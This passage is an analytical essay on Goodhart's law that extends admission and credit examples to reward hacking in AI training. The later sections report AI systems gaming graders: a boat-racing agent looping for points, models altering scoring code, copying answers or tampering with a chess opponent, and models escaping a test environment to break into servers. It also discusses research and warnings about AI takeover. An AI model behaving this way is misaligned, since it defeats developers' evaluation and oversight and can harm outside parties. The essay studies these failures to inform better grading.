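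In the extremal variant, the college selects so strictly that it admits applicants with scores at which the usual relation between score and ability no longer holds. Suppose there is no ordinary noise, but a scanner misreads one answer sheet in 1,000 and gives it a score of 900. With a cut-off of 600, misread sheets account for 0.6 per cent of admissions, and the average ability of those admitted is 652. With a cut-off of 850, they account for 81 per cent, and the average falls to 571. The college could not foresee this from data on applicants who scored between 400 and 700.

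El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm from strict selection depends on how often large errors occur, that is, on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure. They call the law weak if optimising too far is useless and strong if it is harmful. In the example, a cut-off of 900 gives an average ability of 513, hardly better than admitting people at random. If the misread sheets came from applicants with an average ability of 400, the average would be 416, worse than random admission.

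In the causal variant, the college itself changes the score without changing ability. For example, it might notice that high scorers do well in their degrees, so it pays for all applicants to take a course in exam technique. Scores rise by 40 points, but degree results stay the same.

The adversarial variant, which includes gaming a classifier, involves someone else with different goals. Applicants who want a place buy the exam course themselves, and the college admits them in the belief that they are more able. Manheim and Garrabrant would more specifically call such gaming a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The college place corresponds to the bounty, and coaching is a cause of high scores that the college's model left out.

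If applicants instead study, and their ability rises with their scores, the old relation between scores and ability still holds, and the college loses nothing when they aim at the measure. The improvement error assumes this. But the published rule must also accept only truly positive points. In the union of two intervals, half the population can move to the hidden point, where the learner has no data. This is an extremal failure that real improvement doesn't prevent.

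### Giving manipulable data less weight

If some applicants are better at gaming than others, a high score partly measures skill at gaming. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much weight such a score should get. Their model fits a college that awards scholarships in proportion to test scores. An applicant's score is

x = η + mβγ,

where η is the score without gaming, γ is the applicant's gaming ability, m measures how easily people can manipulate the test, and β is the weight the college gives the score. The college wants each scholarship to match η and minimises the average squared error.

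In the main example, m is 1, and η and γ are uncorrelated with variance 1. If the score had no influence on scholarships, nobody would game the test, and a regression of η on x would give x a weight of 1. Once the college uses that weight, people game the test and a new regression gives 0.5. Using 0.5 reduces gaming, so the next regression gives 0.8. The weight eventually settles at 0.68, where a regression on the resulting data gives 0.68 again.

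That still isn't the best weight. The table splits the error into two parts, on the assumption that the college always subtracts the average effect of gaming.

| Weight on the score | Error because gaming obscures η | Error because the weight doesn't fit the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A weight of 0.68 fits the data perfectly, so reducing it slightly adds almost no error of the second kind but noticeably reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. Frankel and Kartik proved that the best weight is always below any positive weight at which refitting settles. In this example, the best weight is 0.59.

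The college has to commit to this weight. With a weight of 0.59, a new regression would give 0.74, and switching to that weight would bring the gaming back. Frankel and Kartik expect competition to make commitment harder, because a college that ignores useful information in the scores loses out to others that use it.

The result depends on what the college wants. Skill at preparing for tests may also help students later. In this example, if more than 38 per cent of the college's interest is in γ, it should give the score more weight than refitting does. The same can be true if it values the effort people put into studying.

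The best weight for a figure that people can game depends partly on how they can game it. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy, 2024) considers borrowers who can either inflate a figure by a fixed amount or leave it alone. If the true figure predicts repayment strongly enough, a lender may do best to give the reported figure extra weight, so that everyone inflates it. The lender can then subtract the fixed amount from every report and predict as well as if nobody had gamed. Borrowers still spend money or effort inflating their figures.

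### When the cost of gaming is known

Goodhart later helped apply his law to machine learning. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who fits a prediction rule to honest data and then publishes it. Their structural model specifies what people want and how hard it is for them to make changes, so the statistician can work out how they would respond to any new rule.

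Suppose the rule gives two features weights of 3 and 4, and changing either feature by a costs 5a²/2. Each person's best response is to raise the first feature by 3/5 and the second by 4/5. This inflates everyone's prediction by 3·(3/5) + 4·(4/5) = 5, which is the sum of the squared weights (25) divided by the cost coefficient (5). Ridge regression, a standard method that limits the sum of squared weights to avoid overfitting, therefore also limits how much gaming inflates predictions.

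The statistician can remove the inflation by subtracting 5 from every prediction. If the cost depends on the percentage change instead, people with larger true values inflate them by more, and the statistician has to reduce the weights. In the example for this case, a weight of 3 falls to 2.11 and people raise that feature by 42 per cent, so the effective weight on the true value is still about 3 (2.11 × 1.42).

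Hennessy and Goodhart also propose a general procedure that covers both cases. Like Levanon and Rosenfeld's method and the one used in Kenya, it predicts how people will respond to each candidate rule and measures the rule's error after that response.

Gaming is wasteful even when the statistician corrects for it perfectly. In the first example, each person spends 2.5 on gaming and gains nothing, but anyone who stopped would do worse because the statistician would still subtract 5. Hennessy and Goodhart show that a planner who counted this waste would choose smaller weights than the statistician does.

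Unlike Frankel and Kartik's college, this statistician loses no information, because gaming is equally hard for everyone and the statistician knows how hard it is. The Kenyan participants differed widely in how easily they could change their phone use, so a real lender is more like the college.

### Graders and reward hacking

Developers also use measures as targets when they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system produces attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of automated tests, a person, or a reward model, which is a program trained to predict which answers people prefer.

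| Classification | AI training |
|---|---|
| True label | Whether the output achieves the intended outcome |
| Published classifier | The grader |
| Move | A change in behaviour that raises the grade |
| Movement set | The behaviours that training or search can find |

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a reward, people usually call it reward hacking. In a 2016 example, an OpenAI program playing a boat-racing game raised its score by circling through three targets and never finished the race.

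Reward models can fail in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example of causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper describes the adversarial variant as unlikely to appear in its experiments, because the models involved were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

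More recent systems do interfere with their tests. In 2025, Palisade Research asked AI models to beat a stronger chess program, and some tried to delete or modify their opponent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that year that recent models had altered scoring code and copied reference answers instead of solving the task. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into servers at the company Hugging Face to get the solution to a benchmark task.

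### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that such behaviour follows from the structure of the problem and that no particular fix will eliminate it. They adapt an economic model of employees who neglect whatever their employer can't measure. In their model, an output has N qualities, such as a program's correctness and readability, and the grader measures K of them. The system divides a limited amount of effort among all N, with diminishing returns.

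Let w be a quality's value to the developer, r its weight in the grade, and λ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the grade drives the system's behaviour. The system behaves as if a graded quality were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an ungraded one only (1 − λ)w. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, only one is graded, with r = w, λ is 1/2, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The system then puts 80 per cent of its effort into the graded quality, while the developer would want 50. The total value of the output is 5 per cent below the best possible.

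Wang and Huang's first theorem generalises this example by showing that ungraded qualities get too little effort and the developer gets less than the best possible value. The theorem assumes that the best plan puts some effort into every quality, because neglecting an ungraded quality that isn't worth any effort doesn't reduce the developer's value.

They also apply the theorem to every evaluator that outputs fewer numbers than there are qualities, and argue that a single overall score is especially bad. This goes too far, because the proof covers only evaluators that ignore some qualities completely. If a single score exactly matched the developer's own valuation of the output, maximising it would give the ideal division of effort.

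The second theorem concerns systems that use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of interacting tools, so the number of qualities grows with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of qualities the grader covers falls towards zero.

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking must get worse without limit, but they prove only that coverage falls. The table extends the earlier example to a case where one in five pairs of tools interacts and the grader covers one quality per tool. The last two columns show how far the total value falls below the best possible.

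| Tools | Qualities | Share graded | Loss if each graded quality keeps r = w | Loss if the total reward equals the value of all qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 5% | 10% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 3% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the fourth column, the loss shrinks because the grader affects so few qualities that it hardly distorts the whole. In the last column, the developer concentrates a large total reward on those few qualities, and the loss grows. The theorem doesn't establish which column is closer to practice, which is an empirical question.

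Wang and Huang also make two conjectures, which they analyze only partially. The first is that above some level of capability, a system will spend effort on making its outputs harder to evaluate, as well as on scoring well under the existing evaluation. The second is that just above this level, a more capable system may be worth less to its developer. Both conjectures also assume that evaluation becomes less complete as systems become more capable.

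### Selecting too hard

A grader's flaws can also do harm without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a developer generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest grade. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers is normally distributed and the grader judges them perfectly, but one answer in 1,000 is of average quality and contains a trick that earns it the top grade.

| Answers generated | Chance of choosing a trick | Average real quality (standard deviations above the mean) |
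|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The grade keeps rising with n, but real quality peaks and then falls back to the average. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that for best-of-n and some related methods, average real quality changes direction at most once. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the result also allows for quality that keeps improving. They also give a method for finding the turning point from examples with both proxy and true scores.

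Developers often lack true scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers should limit how far they optimise it. Maier and colleagues point out that training never fully achieves its stated objective, and that the objective never fully captures what the developer wants. How much harm these gaps cause depends on the size of the error and how heavy its tail is. Maier and colleagues judge the harmful case to be the plausible default, but they have not proved it.

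Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training AI from human feedback, gave a starker warning in Toronto in November 2026. He said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in control and people could not stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes the underlying worry that training rewards systems for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

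Strategic classification models support the part of this warning about grading but can't support the forecast of a takeover, because their agents only want a positive label and never try to take control of the learner.

### How far the comparison holds

The improvement error suits AI training better, because the developer wants a good output and the true label is that of the output the system finally produces. Reward hacking is then a move to a false positive, a bad output that gets rewarded. In the hidden-point example, one false positive can attract every unqualified agent when the reach is large. Similarly, a trick that appears in one answer in 1,000 can come to dominate the system's answers once training rewards it.

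An applicant weighs the benefit of acceptance against the cost of moving, and stops at the cut-off. AI training, by contrast, may keep changing the model's behaviour for as long as the grade can rise. The nearest thing to a cost is a penalty that many methods impose for moving far from the original model, as Khalaf and colleagues describe. The developer sets this penalty and so has some control over how far the model moves. However, the penalty limits the overall change in behaviour, and a damaging trick may need only a small change.

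The reach of an AI system is also large, hard to measure and likely to grow with each generation, so raising the cut-off can't cancel the effect of gaming. Large reach also weakens the guarantees for graders that learn from their mistakes, because Sharma and Sun's bound on mistakes grows in proportion to the number of positions an agent can reach. A language model can produce an astronomical number of outputs, so fixing flaws one at a time may take far too long.

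Conservative graders avoid false positives only if their labels are correct, and human raters sometimes approve answers that are merely persuasive. One such mistake can be enough for training to push a system toward the wrongly approved answer. Conservative graders also reject new answers, including good ones. This matters little for a job applicant, who can move to a profile that the employer already knows to be good, but a system meant to find a new drug is of little use if its grader accepts only known drugs.

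This conflict disappears when a program can check any output, including a new one. A proof checker can accept a proof nobody has seen before, because it verifies each step. The developer still has to make sure the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

The table sets out what the main results would need in order to apply.

| Result | Conditions in AI training |
|---|---|
| If a grader accepts only truly good outputs, no move can produce a false positive | The grader really has no false positives. The size of the reach and the cause of the move don't matter |
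| Learning such a grader from examples | Correct labels, a true rule within a known class, and a class with the right structure, such as being intersection-closed |
| A hidden false positive can ruin a grader that fits all its data | Training can reach the flaw and favours it over a real solution |
| Raising the cut-off cancels gaming | A known reach that is the same for every system, which is unlikely |
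| Manipulable data should get less weight | Systems differ in how much they exploit the measure, and the developer can commit to the lower weight |

The original models fit better when the agent is an AI company and the classifier is a public benchmark. The company wants a high rank, knows how the benchmark works and pays for any changes to its AI model. It can improve the model's general ability or train it narrowly on questions like those in the benchmark. A customer who relies on the ranking can't easily tell which the company did, much like the employer who can't tell study from coaching.
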